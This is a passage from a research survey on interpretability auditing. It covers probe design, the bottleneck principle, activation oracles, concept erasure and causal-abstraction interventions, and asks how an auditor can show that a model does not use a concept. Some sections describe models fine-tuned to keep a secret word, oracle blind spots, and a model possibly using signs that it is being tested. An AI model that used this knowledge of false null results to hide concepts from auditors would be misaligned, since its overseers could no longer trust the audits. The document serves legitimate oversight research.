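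*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* treats the two older positions as answers to different questions: an expressive probe better estimates whether information is present at all, and a linear probe tests whether it is linearly decodable. Neither question is about what the rest of the model can do. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* accepts that nonlinear probes are sometimes necessary and proposes a criterion for which families of them are principled. By this criterion, a family should stay the same under an affine change of the activations' coordinates, which an auditor can check without knowing anything about the later layers.

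## The case for a probe that copies the model's own component

If an auditor wants to know what a model can do with a concept, the model's own later computation is a natural standard for the probe. In a 2022 paper at the language-processing conference EMNLP, Pimentel and colleagues made this a rule, the architectural bottleneck principle. They wrote that to estimate how much information a component could extract, "a probe should look exactly like the component". The auditor picks a part of the model, such as one attention head, builds a copy with random weights, and trains the copy to predict the concept from the activations that the original receives. The copy can represent exactly the functions that the original could compute under some setting of its weights.

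The idea had a forerunner in neuroscience, where researchers had long trained decoders to read stimuli from brain activity. An unlimited decoder might identify objects from retinal activity, but that wouldn't show that the retina recognises objects. Neuroscientists called this problem "decoding from the retina", and many used linear decoders to avoid it because they thought these best imitated what the next brain region can read. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, accepted the reasoning but doubted that it always leads to linear decoders. They argued that testing whether later stages can use a feature requires a decoder that mimics how those stages would extract it. Many computations inside neurons are nonlinear, and so are most of the steps between a language model's layers. They asked researchers to justify precisely the limits they put on a probe,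 but did not propose a rule for setting them.

Pimentel and colleagues presented their rule as connecting the older positions. At a model's last layer, the component is a linear map followed by a softmax, so the rule prescribes the linear probe that Alain and Bengio used. If a component can extract everything the activations encode, copying it gives the strongest possible probe. They added that the rule implicitly controls for ease of extraction, because copying a component limits the probe's capacity. The linear case is exact, but the other two connections are looser. Few components can extract nearly everything. And a component may be able to compute a function that takes a huge number of examples to learn. The concept would then be hard to extract as measured by Voita and Titov's description length, but fully extractable under the bottleneck principle.

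Under the principle, the $\mathcal{V}$ in V-information should be the set of functions that the component can compute over all settings of its weights.

### From a failed copy to an absent concept

Pimentel and colleagues used the principle to measure how much a component could extract. An auditor with a null result would use it to argue for absence:

1. Whatever its weights, the component computes only functions in $\mathcal{V}$. (This follows from the architecture.)
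2. The best predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ does no better on the concept than a predictor without the activations, so $I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = 0$. (This is empirical.)
3. So no setting of the component's weights could extract the concept from these activations.
4. The trained weights are one such setting, so the trained component does not extract the concept either.

The argument is valid, but it doesn't require an exact copy. If no function in a large family can read the concept, then no function in any family inside it can either. $\mathcal{V}$ can therefore include other functions, as long as it includes all of the component's own. An exact copy is the smallest family that supports the conclusion. In practice, a much larger family is less useful because it is more likely to include a function that can read the concept, and then there is no null result to argue from.

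The empirical premise is harder to establish than it looks, because the auditor observes only one trained probe's score on one test set, not the best predictor in $\mathcal{V}$. To infer the premise from this score, the auditor must assume that training came close to finding the best predictor, that the test set was large enough to reveal a small effect, and that its texts resemble those the model will process in use.

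To test what a component can "extract", an auditor also has to choose how to read its output as a prediction, since an attention head or an MLP block doesn't output a label for the auditor's concept. The auditor also has to choose a score. As the simplified country example showed, a family can have zero V-information and still beat chance on accuracy. Pimentel and colleagues note that one can define the same maximum for scores other than bits, such as the accuracy of a parser. An auditor who cares about accuracy would therefore need a null result on accuracy as well.

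In the BlueDot network, the probe's success depends on which component the auditor copies. The layer after the puzzle layer applies a linear map and then a ReLU. If the auditor copies that layer and adds a linear readout, the result is an MLP probe with one hidden layer, the type that found the country feature. A probe that copies only the linear map is linear and fails, which would correctly show the limits of that map but would be little evidence about the network.

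### A probe in the form of an attention head

Pimentel and colleagues tested their principle on syntax. A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "The dog barked", "The" depends on "dog", "dog" depends on "barked", and "barked" is the root. The team chose to copy attention heads because these are the only components of a transformer that have access to several words at once. Many researchers had also claimed, though others disputed it, that heads use syntax to compute their attention weights.

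Their "attentional probe" works as follows:

1. Freeze the model and record the vector $r_i$ of each word $i$ at a chosen layer.
2. Score every pair of words with a key matrix $K$ and a query matrix $Q$: $\alpha_{ij} = (K r_i)^\top (Q r_j)$. Both matrices project the vectors down to 64 dimensions, as the heads of the original models do.
3. Apply a softmax, so that the weights for each word $i$ add up to 1:

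$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\alpha_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{\alpha_{ij'}}}$$

4. Multiply the weights along the edges of a tree $a$, and divide by the sum of the same product over all possible trees:

$$q(a \mid r) = \frac{\prod_{(i,j) \in a} w_{ij}}{\sum_{a'} \prod_{(i,j) \in a'} w_{ij}}$$

5. Starting from random values, adjust $K$ and $Q$ to raise the probability of the correct trees in a treebank, a collection of sentences with their syntax marked.

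The sum over all trees has far too many terms to compute one by one. The English sentences had 15 words on average, and 15 words can form about 29 quadrillion trees. The matrix–tree theorem gives the sum as a determinant, which a computer can evaluate quickly.

The probe differs slightly from the model's own attention heads. A dependency tree needs a root, so Pimentel and colleagues gave the probe an extra vector of zeros to represent it, which the model's heads do not have. The probe also stops after computing the attention weights, whereas a real head then uses them to combine information from different words. The experiment therefore measures how much syntactic information a head could use while computing its weights.

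### How much syntax the heads could extract

The researchers ran the probe on three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. The table gives the best layer of each for English.

| Model | Best layer | Extractable by the probe | Share of the estimated 31.2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 bits | 90% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 bits | 82% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 bits | 89% |

Both ends of this scale are estimates. For the bottom, Pimentel and colleagues trained a version of the probe that received a learned vector for each word's position instead of the activations. A score of zero would mean that the activations add nothing to the information in the positions. For the top, they trained 50 versions of a more powerful parser, which passes each word's vector through an MLP before scoring the pairs, and used the best estimate. They used this estimate as the total for all three models because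 they had argued in 2020 that the activations carry as much information as the sentence itself.

The pattern was similar for Basque, Tamil and Turkish, which the researchers tested with a multilingual version of BERT. Turkish sentences held only about 15 bits, compared with roughly 31 in the other languages. They suspected this was because the Turkish sentences were the shortest, at 10 words on average.

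The probe could not extract most of the syntactic information from a BERT with random weights. This shows an advantage of limiting the probe to what an attention head can do. The probe had the same form in both cases, so the difference must come from the activations, where training had put syntax into a form that a head could read. A perfect unlimited probe would probably have found no difference, because a transformer with random weights also tends to keep different sentences distinct.

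### What a smaller family misses

Earlier researchers had often studied syntax with a narrower probe. The structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning proposed in 2019, applies a single learned projection to every word and reads the tree from the distances between the results. To imitate it, Pimentel and colleagues forced $K$ and $Q$ to be the same matrix $B$:

$$\alpha_{ij} = (B r_i)^\top (B r_j) = \alpha_{ji}$$

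The score from word $i$ to word $j$ then always equals the score from $j$ to $i$. In English, the best of these symmetric probes recovered 23 bits, 5 fewer than the attentional probe.

Symmetric probes are a special case of attentional probes. A real head has separate key and query matrices, so its architecture doesn't prevent it from extracting the 5 bits that the symmetric probe misses. Treating the symmetric probe's result as the limit would understate by nearly a fifth the information BERT's heads could use.

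A symmetric probe can completely miss a concept that depends on direction alone. Suppose each noun has the vector (1, 0) and each verb has the vector (0, 1), and an auditor wants to tell noun–verb pairs from verb–noun pairs by their scores. With $K = (1\;\;0)$ and $Q = (0\;\;1)$, the score from noun to verb is 1 and the score from verb to noun is 0, so a head can tell them apart perfectly. If the probe uses a single matrix $B = (a\;\;b)$ in place of both, the two scores both equal $ab$, so it can't tell the pairs apart however much data it has.

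### An upper bound on use

A head could extract 28.0 bits, but this doesn't show that any of BERT's heads does. To find out, Pimentel and colleagues replaced the probe's weights in the tree formula with the attention weights from BERT's trained heads, then measured how many words the resulting trees attached correctly. No head's weights strongly resembled a syntax tree, and every head scored far below the probe. The heads might still use syntax collectively, with each handling some of the relations, or a head could use syntactic information without its weights resembling a tree. The researchers concluded that whether these models use the information remains an open question.

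They concede that this is the more interesting question and that their method only bounds the answer. If $f^*$ is the function that the trained component computes, then

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{f^*[r](y)}\right] \;\leq\; I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y)$$

because $f^*$ is a member of $\mathcal{V}$ and so cannot beat the best one. How close the two sides are is unknown.

A high upper bound is weak evidence that a model uses a concept. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how loose the bound can be with a thought experiment that adds one neuron to a layer of a language model. The neuron records whether the subject of the sentence is masculine or feminine, but it has no outgoing weights, so it can't affect the output. Even a linear probe would read gender from this neuron perfectly. So would a copy of the next layer, since different weights could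 use the neuron even though the trained model doesn't.

Copying the model's own component helps more with showing that a model does not use a concept than with showing that it does. The most that any setting of the component's weights could extract is an upper bound on what the trained weights extract. If that bound is zero, the trained component extracts nothing, and the auditor doesn't need to know how it works. A small bound is also useful. If no setting could extract more than 0.05 bits about a yes/no concept with even odds, the trained component extracts at most 0.05 bits, and this stays true if a developer retrains it without changing the earlier layers. Retraining the earlier layers would change the activations, and the auditor would have to start again.

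An experiment approaches this bound from below, because a trained probe can score lower than the best member of $\mathcal{V}$ but not higher, apart from chance variation in the test set. The probe extracted 28.0 bits, so an attention head could extract that much too. A low score, however, limits what the model uses only if training found a predictor close to the best one. Pimentel and colleagues expected training to do so for a family as small as one attention head, but not for a copy of the whole of BERT.

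### What "exploitable" means

Philosophers have arrived at a similar idea by asking what it takes for a model to represent something. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) splits a model at a given layer into an encoder, which produces the activations, and a decoder, which turns them into an output. Harding proposes three criteria for saying that the activations represent a property: they carry information about it, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. The third criterion lets us explain mistakes. If BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, the reason might be that its activations misrepresent "waltzes" as a verb.

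Harding argues that a successful probe shows that the information is "exploitable", a term from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. This requires the correlation between the activations and the property to hold across a range of cases and not be a coincidence, and a probe that predicts well on new inputs is evidence of both. But this only shows that some decoder could exploit the information. To learn about the model's own decoder, Harding uses probes as "proxies" for the ways it might read the property, and suggests admitting only linear probes for which no smaller probe of the same type does at least as well. Harding says both constraints can be overridden and leaves open what fully makes a good proxy.

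Requiring a probe to be linear or small doesn't give an auditor much help with a null result. Linearity is a good guide only if the decoder reads the property linearly, which is what is in doubt. The size constraint helps the auditor choose among probes that succeed, but if probes of every size tried score at chance, it doesn't indicate how large a probe to try before giving up.

Harding comes closest to the bottleneck principle by suggesting, in a footnote, that the probe's architecture be compared with the decoder's using a measure of complexity from statistical learning theory. This is weaker than copying the decoder, because two architectures can be equally complex and still be able to compute different functions. Harding also interprets control tasks as a way to rule out probes that memorise, on the assumption that the decoder couldn't handle the property by memorisation. But Yetman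 accepts that language models sometimes use memorised look-up tables, so an auditor who wants to claim that a property is absent can't safely exclude probes that memorise.

Harding distinguishes between using a probe as a proxy for the decoder and using it to locate the layer where information is easiest to read. A very simple linear probe can locate information well even if the decoder reads it nonlinearly. If the probe fails at some layer, the information is not easy to read there, but the failure isn't evidence about what the decoder can do.

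Yetman defines the information in an internal state as exploitable by a system if the system's behaviour can depend on that state in a way that fits what the state is about. A map of Toronto meets this condition for someone who can navigate by it, but not for someone who can only use it to soak up spilled milk. Yetman leaves readers to choose a theory of what "can" means, and the choice matters a great deal for a neural network. Someone who has never studied Russian can't read a Russian map in one sense, but can in another, because they could learn. The bottleneck principle uses the second sense and treats the component's architecture as the limit on what it could learn. Its null results are therefore stronger than most audits of a finished model need, and its positive results are weaker than those audits need.

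Yetman concludes that if at least one carefully selected probe succeeds, the target network can exploit the information. This follows only if the later layers can compute what the probe computes. They can for a linear probe in the middle of a deep network, but an MLP probe on the final layer could extract information that the model's own linear readout cannot. A probe that copies the model's own component avoids this mistake, and also the opposite mistake of concluding that the model can't use information because a probe weaker than its later layers failed to extract it.

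### Later work on the principle

The principle has not settled how expressive a probe should be. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports continuing disagreement and treats its own results as relative to the decoder it used, in the sense of V-information.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* also derives its affine criterion from the model, but with a different argument. If two models always produce the same output scores, then under standard assumptions their final activations differ only by an affine change of coordinates. The paper proves that any probe family that meets the criterion and has a fixed, finite number of adjustable coefficients must consist of the polynomials up to some degree, with linear probes as degree 1. On a task about agreement between words, simple degree-2 probes beat linear ones by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points of AUC across several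 sizes of the Pythia language model.

For attention, a probe that copies the model's own component is nearly the same as a polynomial probe. The score $(K r_i)^\top (Q r_j)$ is a sum of 64 products, each multiplying a linear projection of one word by a linear projection of the other, so it is a polynomial of degree 2. The two probes differ for MLP blocks, because a ReLU network is not a polynomial. The symmetry argument also concerns the model's final readout, so by itself it can't show that a polynomial probe covers everything the layers after a middle layer could compute.

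Pimentel has since helped extend the idea of a restricted family to causal abstraction. This method tests whether a network implements a given algorithm by swapping parts of its internal state between inputs and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Before the swap, a learned invertible map separates the activations into parts that stand for the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if this map can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild assumptions any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task. In experiments with Pythia models, sufficiently complex maps produced a near-perfect match even for networks with random weights. The paper therefore defines the test relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted maps, much as V-information is defined relative to a family of permitted probes.

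However, Sutter and colleagues, who include Pimentel, say that the choice of $\mathcal{V}$ in this setting reflects assumptions about how networks encode information, rather than the form of a later component. They cite the 2022 paper among the evidence that networks encode some features nonlinearly. Its experiment supports this only modestly, because it compared attention-style probes with a deeper parser and included no linear probe. They also show that restricting the family does not by itself prevent false positives in causal abstraction. A linear map can combine the inert gender neuron with a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping the combined feature then makes gender appear to determine the verb's number.

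## The case for testing the trained model instead

For some questions, such as whether a lender's model discriminates by sex, only the trained model's decisions matter. Some researchers therefore judge whether information is absent from the activations by what the trained model does with them, not by what its architecture could do after retraining. They either read the activations with the model's own frozen layers or change the activations and observe the effect on the output.

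In some cases, a probe reads something that has little to do with the model's output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* traced which internal features of the language model Gemma-2-2B raised a toxicity probe's score and which made the model choose its next token. Removing the features that mattered only to the probe cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 but did not change the next token in any prompt. When the features that mattered only to the token were removed, the token changed in every prompt and the probe's score moved by 0.7. The two sets of features were less separate for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the token in 25% of prompts. The test counted only changes to the top token, so the toxicity features may still have affected that token's probability or the text that came later.

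### Reading with the model's own layers

The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies the model's last step to a middle layer. It skips the remaining layers, normalises the residual stream, compares it with every token's output vector and applies the softmax. Nothing needs training, so the probe family contains a single function. If the token "France" gets a low score, the activations do not yet point towards that token's output vector. The skipped layers might still use information about the country in some other form, or convert it to that direction later.

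Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found such a gap. They fine-tuned 20 copies of the language model Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which the model must not say a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon". Linear probes on the activations identified the word almost perfectly in every type of conversation tested. The logit lens, applied to the average difference between the activations of the fine-tuned and original models, ranked the word highly when the model was giving hints, but did little better than a shuffled baseline in some conversations where the model refused to answer or discussed something else. However, the probes may have identified the copy instead of the word, because the same fine-tuned copies appeared in their training and test data.

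The tuned lens, from Nora Belrose and colleagues, adds a learned affine map for each layer before the final step. They train this map to reproduce the model's final prediction, which corrects for middle layers that use different coordinates from the last one. But apart from the normalisation, each token's score is still a linear function of the activations, so the lens cannot in general square a projection, as the BlueDot country feature required. Because it is trained to match the final prediction, the lens may also miss a concept that the model uses to choose its next word but isn't about to name, so failing to find a concept doesn't show that the model isn't using it.

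Patchscopes gives the frozen model more opportunity to compute by passing the activation through many of its nonlinear layers. A researcher inserts the activation at a placeholder in a new prompt, asks a question about it, and lets the same model write an answer. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested this as a baseline for its own method on seven classification tasks, including identifying a text's language and a news story's topic. The frozen models scored near chance. Karvonen and colleagues thought the prompt format was the likely reason, rather than a basic inability to do the task. The model's layers learned to process activations in their usual place, so they may be unable to use a middle-layer vector at an unfamiliar position, even if the model uses it constantly in ordinary text.

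### Readers trained from a copy of the model

An activation oracle keeps the question-and-answer format but fine-tunes the copy that does the reading. Karvonen and colleagues insert an activation $v$ into the copy's residual stream $h$ at a placeholder, just after the second layer:

$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The scaling gives the inserted vector the same length as the one already there. The oracles trained on about a million examples of three types: questions about the instructions a model had received, yes/no classification tasks, and predicting the words before or after the recorded activations. The best oracles could answer questions unlike those in training. On one version of the secret-word game, they found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

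An oracle has both more and less power than the layers it stands in for. An activation from halfway up the model passes through nearly the whole network again, about twice as many layers as originally remained above it. The original model's remaining layers might therefore be too shallow to do what the oracle can. But the oracle is trained to answer general questions, without labels for the auditor's concept, so a reader trained on that concept might succeed where the oracle fails.

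An oracle can miss much of what a model knows. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 fictional people, such as their favourite foods, and recorded activations from a prompt that gave only a person's name. The oracles for three open-weight models recovered about 14% of the facts from these activations, while the fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly when asked directly. Perhaps the models look up a fact only when asked for it, so little of it can be read from the activations at the name. Whether or not this is the reason, an oracle's wrong answer about someone's favourite food would be poor evidence that the model didn't know it.

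A more basic difficulty is that an oracle rarely returns a null result. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles often gave an answer even when their confidence was low. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that an oracle's written statement of confidence can be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. A correct answer is also hard to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and then answer from the text. It would then resemble the ideal probe that recovers the prompt and computes the answer itself.

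Bersia and Gaintseva showed that training an oracle can create a blind spot. They trained oracles on activations from their secret-word models and expected each to become especially good at recovering its own model's word. For models trained to give helpful hints, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B recovered the exact word in 94% of cases. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret word recovered it in 71%, and those trained on a model with the same word in 35%. When one model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the "leaf" oracles gave a high probability to "moon" and a low one to "leaf", and the "moon" oracles did the reverse.

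The information had reached the oracles, because linear probes on their activations at layer 33 could still identify the word well above the one-in-five chance level. Undoing the fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 alone restored much of the probability the oracle gave to the word. An auditor who relied on the oracle's answers would have wrongly concluded that the model didn't represent the word, when fine-tuning had made the oracle less likely to name it. The experiment covered one base model and five words, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

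A newer design is meant to check whether a description is complete. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description alone. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the pair is scored on how closely the rebuilt vector resembles the original. A poor score is a sign that the text has left something out, which ordinary oracles do not provide. A good score is still weak evidence that a concept missing from the description is also missing from the activation, because a concept that accounts for a tiny share of the vector's variation can be left out with almost no effect on the score.

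All these readers test whether some process can put the concept into words. A model could use a concept in every decision even if none of the readers named it, just as BERT could use syntax even if none of its frozen attention heads resembled a syntax tree. Testing directly whether the model uses a concept requires changing the activations.

### Removing a concept

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, reasoned that if a model uses a property for some task, then removing the property should make the model worse at that task. They tested this on BERT, which learned to predict words hidden from it in a text. Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection, works as follows:

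1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project the activations so that this classifier can no longer tell them apart. For a classifier with a single weight vector $\theta$, the projection is $P = I - \theta\theta^\top / \|\theta\|^2$, which deletes the component along $\theta$.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until a classifier scores within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label.

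The activations are then guarded against linear probes, meaning no linear probe can predict the property better than chance, at least judging by the classifiers that were trained. Elazar and colleagues passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measured how often it predicted the right word. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions from BERT's 768 dimensions. Before any removal, BERT predicted the right word about 94% of the time, because the word was visible in the input in this version of the experiment.

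| Property | Linear probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named-entity type | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
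| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with a property's importance for word prediction (0.085 across the six properties). The results for part of speech are the most convincing, because removing it did far more damage than removing random directions. Elazar and colleagues also counted dependency labels as important, but the evidence is weaker. Removing them took out 738 of 768 dimensions, which leaves very little information of any kind, and random removal accounts for about 82 of the 87 points that BERT lost.

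"Amnesic Probing" includes a second check because removing one property can also remove others that correlate with it. The check gives the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrains its output layer. For the 12 parts of speech, word accuracy rose to 97.3%, so losing the labels could explain the damage. For dependency labels, it reached only 73.8%, which suggests that the procedure also removed other information.

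Phrase boundaries are the closest case to an auditor's null result. A linear probe could find them, but removing them did no harm, and Elazar and colleagues concluded that BERT wasn't using them at this stage. When they hid the word from BERT, as in its original training, removing phrase starts lowered word accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. Random removal lowered it by less than half a point in each case. These small losses suggest that BERT may make some use of phrase boundaries when it has to guess a word from context. A claim that a model doesn't use a property should therefore specify the task as well as the layer.

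### Removal needs a probe family too

The removal procedure deletes only the information its classifiers can detect. On the BlueDot puzzle layer, a linear classifier for "country" does no better than chance, so the procedure would stop before removing any directions. The network would still answer the country question as accurately as before. An auditor might conclude that the network did not use the country information at that layer, even though it could not have answered without it.

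Elazar and colleagues wrote that if a probe for some information scores at chance, the model cannot use that information. With a linear probe, this holds at the last layer but not at earlier ones. Researchers have since built kernelised versions of erasure that also remove some nonlinear encodings, but they still have to choose the kernel.

Removal can also mislead in the opposite way. In the BlueDot network, the direction that carries "food" also carries much of the information about "country", encoded as distance from zero along that direction. Deleting the direction to test whether the network uses "food" would probably damage the country answer as well. The check with restored labels could reveal this, because restoring the food labels would not repair the country answer.

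### Grammatical number in BERT

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) made sure in advance that the model used the concept by choosing a task that a model can solve only with information about grammatical number. The task is to pick the verb form that agrees with its subject. In a sentence such as "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", BERT must prefer "goes" to "go" despite the plural noun in between. Earlier work had shown that BERT does this well on their dataset of Wikipedia sentences.

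They first measured V-information with a linear probe. At each of BERT's 12 layers, the probe removed nearly all the uncertainty about whether a noun or verb was singular or plural. They then used iterative nullspace projection to delete what the probe had found, and checked the effect on later layers and on the agreement task.

The interventions gave strong evidence that BERT relies on a linear encoding of grammatical number. They also showed that BERT relies on separate subspaces for nouns and verbs. The probe's scores did not reveal this separation, because a single linear probe could read number from both. Number information passed from the noun to its verb between the third and eighth layers, mostly indirectly, through other words in the sentence.

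The choice of task also affects how to interpret a failure. If deleting the linear encoding had left agreement intact, Lasri and colleagues could have concluded only that they had deleted the wrong encoding, because BERT would still have needed the subject's number to choose the verb. An auditor usually has no task that is known to require the deleted information. For example, nobody may know whether a model uses signs that it is being tested. If its behaviour doesn't change after an auditor deletes an encoding of those signs, the model might not use them, or it might get them from something the auditor didn't delete.

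### Redundant copies

A network may keep the same information in more than one place. For example, a layer might read a concept from one set of neurons and fall back on a second set if the first goes quiet. Deleting either set alone would change nothing, and only deleting both would reveal that the network depends on the concept. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from neuroscience. In a region of the mouse cortex, both hemispheres show activity that predicts an upcoming movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended.

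Similarly, Hu and colleagues cite earlier findings that when researchers disable some of a language model's attention heads, later parts of the model partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. Iterative projection removes all linear copies of the information from a vector, but it leaves any nonlinear copies there and any copies at other positions in the text. Grammatical number reaches BERT's verbs mostly through other words, so removing it from the noun's vector after it has begun to spread would leave usable copies elsewhere.

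An auditor can delete the concept at every position and in several layers at once, but the more they delete, the more likely they are to damage the model in unrelated ways. The dependency-label result shows how quickly this damage can obscure the effect the auditor wants to measure.

### Swapping a value instead of deleting it

An interchange intervention, the kind of swap used in causal abstraction, replaces a concept's value with its value from another input instead of erasing the concept. Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that a model adds two-digit numbers by computing a yes/no variable for whether to carry a one. The researcher picks a base problem that needs a carry, 27 + 64 = 91, and a source problem that does not, 18 + 11 = 29. If the model has such a variable, copying its value from the source to the base should remove the carry and change the answer from 91 to 81.

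In a real network the variable may be spread over many neurons. The researcher therefore learns an invertible map $\phi$ from the activations to new coordinates, and reserves a block $S$ of those coordinates for the variable. The swap is

$$r' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(r^{\text{source}})_S,\ \phi(r^{\text{base}})_{\bar S}\big)$$

where $\bar S$ is all the other coordinates. The rest of the network then runs on $r'$. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of test pairs for which the network's new output matches the one the hypothesis predicts. This is a demanding test in one respect, since random damage would rarely turn 91 into exactly 81.

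To claim that a variable is absent, a researcher has to show that no suitable map exists, and so must first decide which maps to allow. In an experiment by Sutter and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B got over 99% of the sums right, but a map that only rotated its activations could not align them well with the carry variable. Alignment succeeded when they let the map also stretch and skew two of the rotated dimensions. This slight change in the allowed maps would have determined whether a researcher reported finding the carry variable.

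Sutter and colleagues argue that the successful map was misleading. Within those two dimensions, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and a perpendicular direction pushed the answer up or down by ten. The map had combined the two directions. Deleting both dimensions reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model barely relied on them for addition, but not proof, because, as they acknowledge, other parts of the model may have compensated. Deleting random pairs of dimensions left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points, so the 0.3-point drop may not be pure noise.

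### The non-linear representation dilemma

With no limit on the map, interchange interventions almost never give a null result. The theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by which any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it, rests on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
2. Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
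4. The steps of the algorithm fit the order of the network's layers, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption, that the activations identify the input, also made mutual information useless for an auditor of language models. If it holds, a sufficiently complex map can compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, then output activations that make the network produce that answer. The map has to encode detailed information about both the inputs and the network, which the paper describes as an extreme form of overfitting.

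The experiments tested whether researchers could learn such maps in practice. In one task, the network receives four short vectors, $x_1$ to $x_4$, and must say whether "is $x_1$ equal to $x_2$?" and "is $x_3$ equal to $x_4$?" have the same answer. The network was an MLP with three layers of 16 neurons, and the hypothesis was that it works out each equality separately before comparing the results. With linear maps, accuracy dropped sharply in the third layer, which might suggest that the layer no longer encoded the two equalities. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers. The most complex map even reached over 80% on an MLP with random weights, where guessing gives about 50%.

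The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The model reads a text in which one of two people gives something to the other, and it must name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, the order in which the names appear. Nonlinear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. After training, only the two larger models could do the task, but the researchers could also align the two smaller ones with the algorithm, less accurately. For the largest model, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect alignment at every stage of training, including long before the model began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

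The theorem does not cover these networks, because a random network or a model that fails the task violates its fifth assumption. Their alignment is an empirical finding, and in one respect it is more worrying than the proof, since scores were high even where the trained weights did not perform the algorithm's computation.

The paper suggests that generalisation may help to separate real matches from spurious ones. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from training. When the researchers used entirely different names in the 410-million-parameter model, even complex maps failed on the random version. On the trained version, the nonlinear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. This is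 only one task, but auditors can apply the same check by keeping some names, topics or phrasings out of the map's training data.

The same experiments show how easily an intervention can produce a false null. For a third algorithm, which copies $x_1$ into a separate variable, accuracy stayed around 50% on the trained MLP with every type of map. A search of 1.28 million inputs found no two with the same activations, so the researchers attributed the failure to the map's limited capacity. The map fitted 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy but never exceeded 55% on the full training set. Training time also mattered. For the smallest random Pythia model, the map's loss stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then fell suddenly, so someone who stopped at step 5,000 might have reported that no alignment existed.

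### Whether intervention avoids the choice

Intervention improves the evidence that a model uses a concept, because it tests the trained weights directly. But to claim that something is absent, an auditor still has to choose how expressive the tool should be. An auditor who restricts the classifiers or maps too much will miss encodings that the model uses, and one who puts no limits on the maps will find whatever algorithm they propose. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* says this revives the old argument over probe complexity, which it says the probing literature never resolved. It recommends deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to think the features are linear.

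Defenders of causal abstraction can reply that linear maps have worked well so far. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) stated that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. But researchers searching mainly with linear maps would probably have missed such variables. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends safeguards for scoring, such as changing more than one variable at a time, but concedes that these only reduce the risk of maps being made complex enough to pass.

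One version of the swap needs no map or probe family. It uses two inputs that differ only in the concept, and copies the whole activation vector from one run to the other at a chosen layer and position. If the output doesn't change, the model isn't using the concept through that vector for that pair of inputs, however the concept is encoded. The concept could still affect the output through other positions. Swapping every position in the layer would rule this out, but the model would then produce its output for the other input, so the test would amount to running the model on both inputs and comparing the results.

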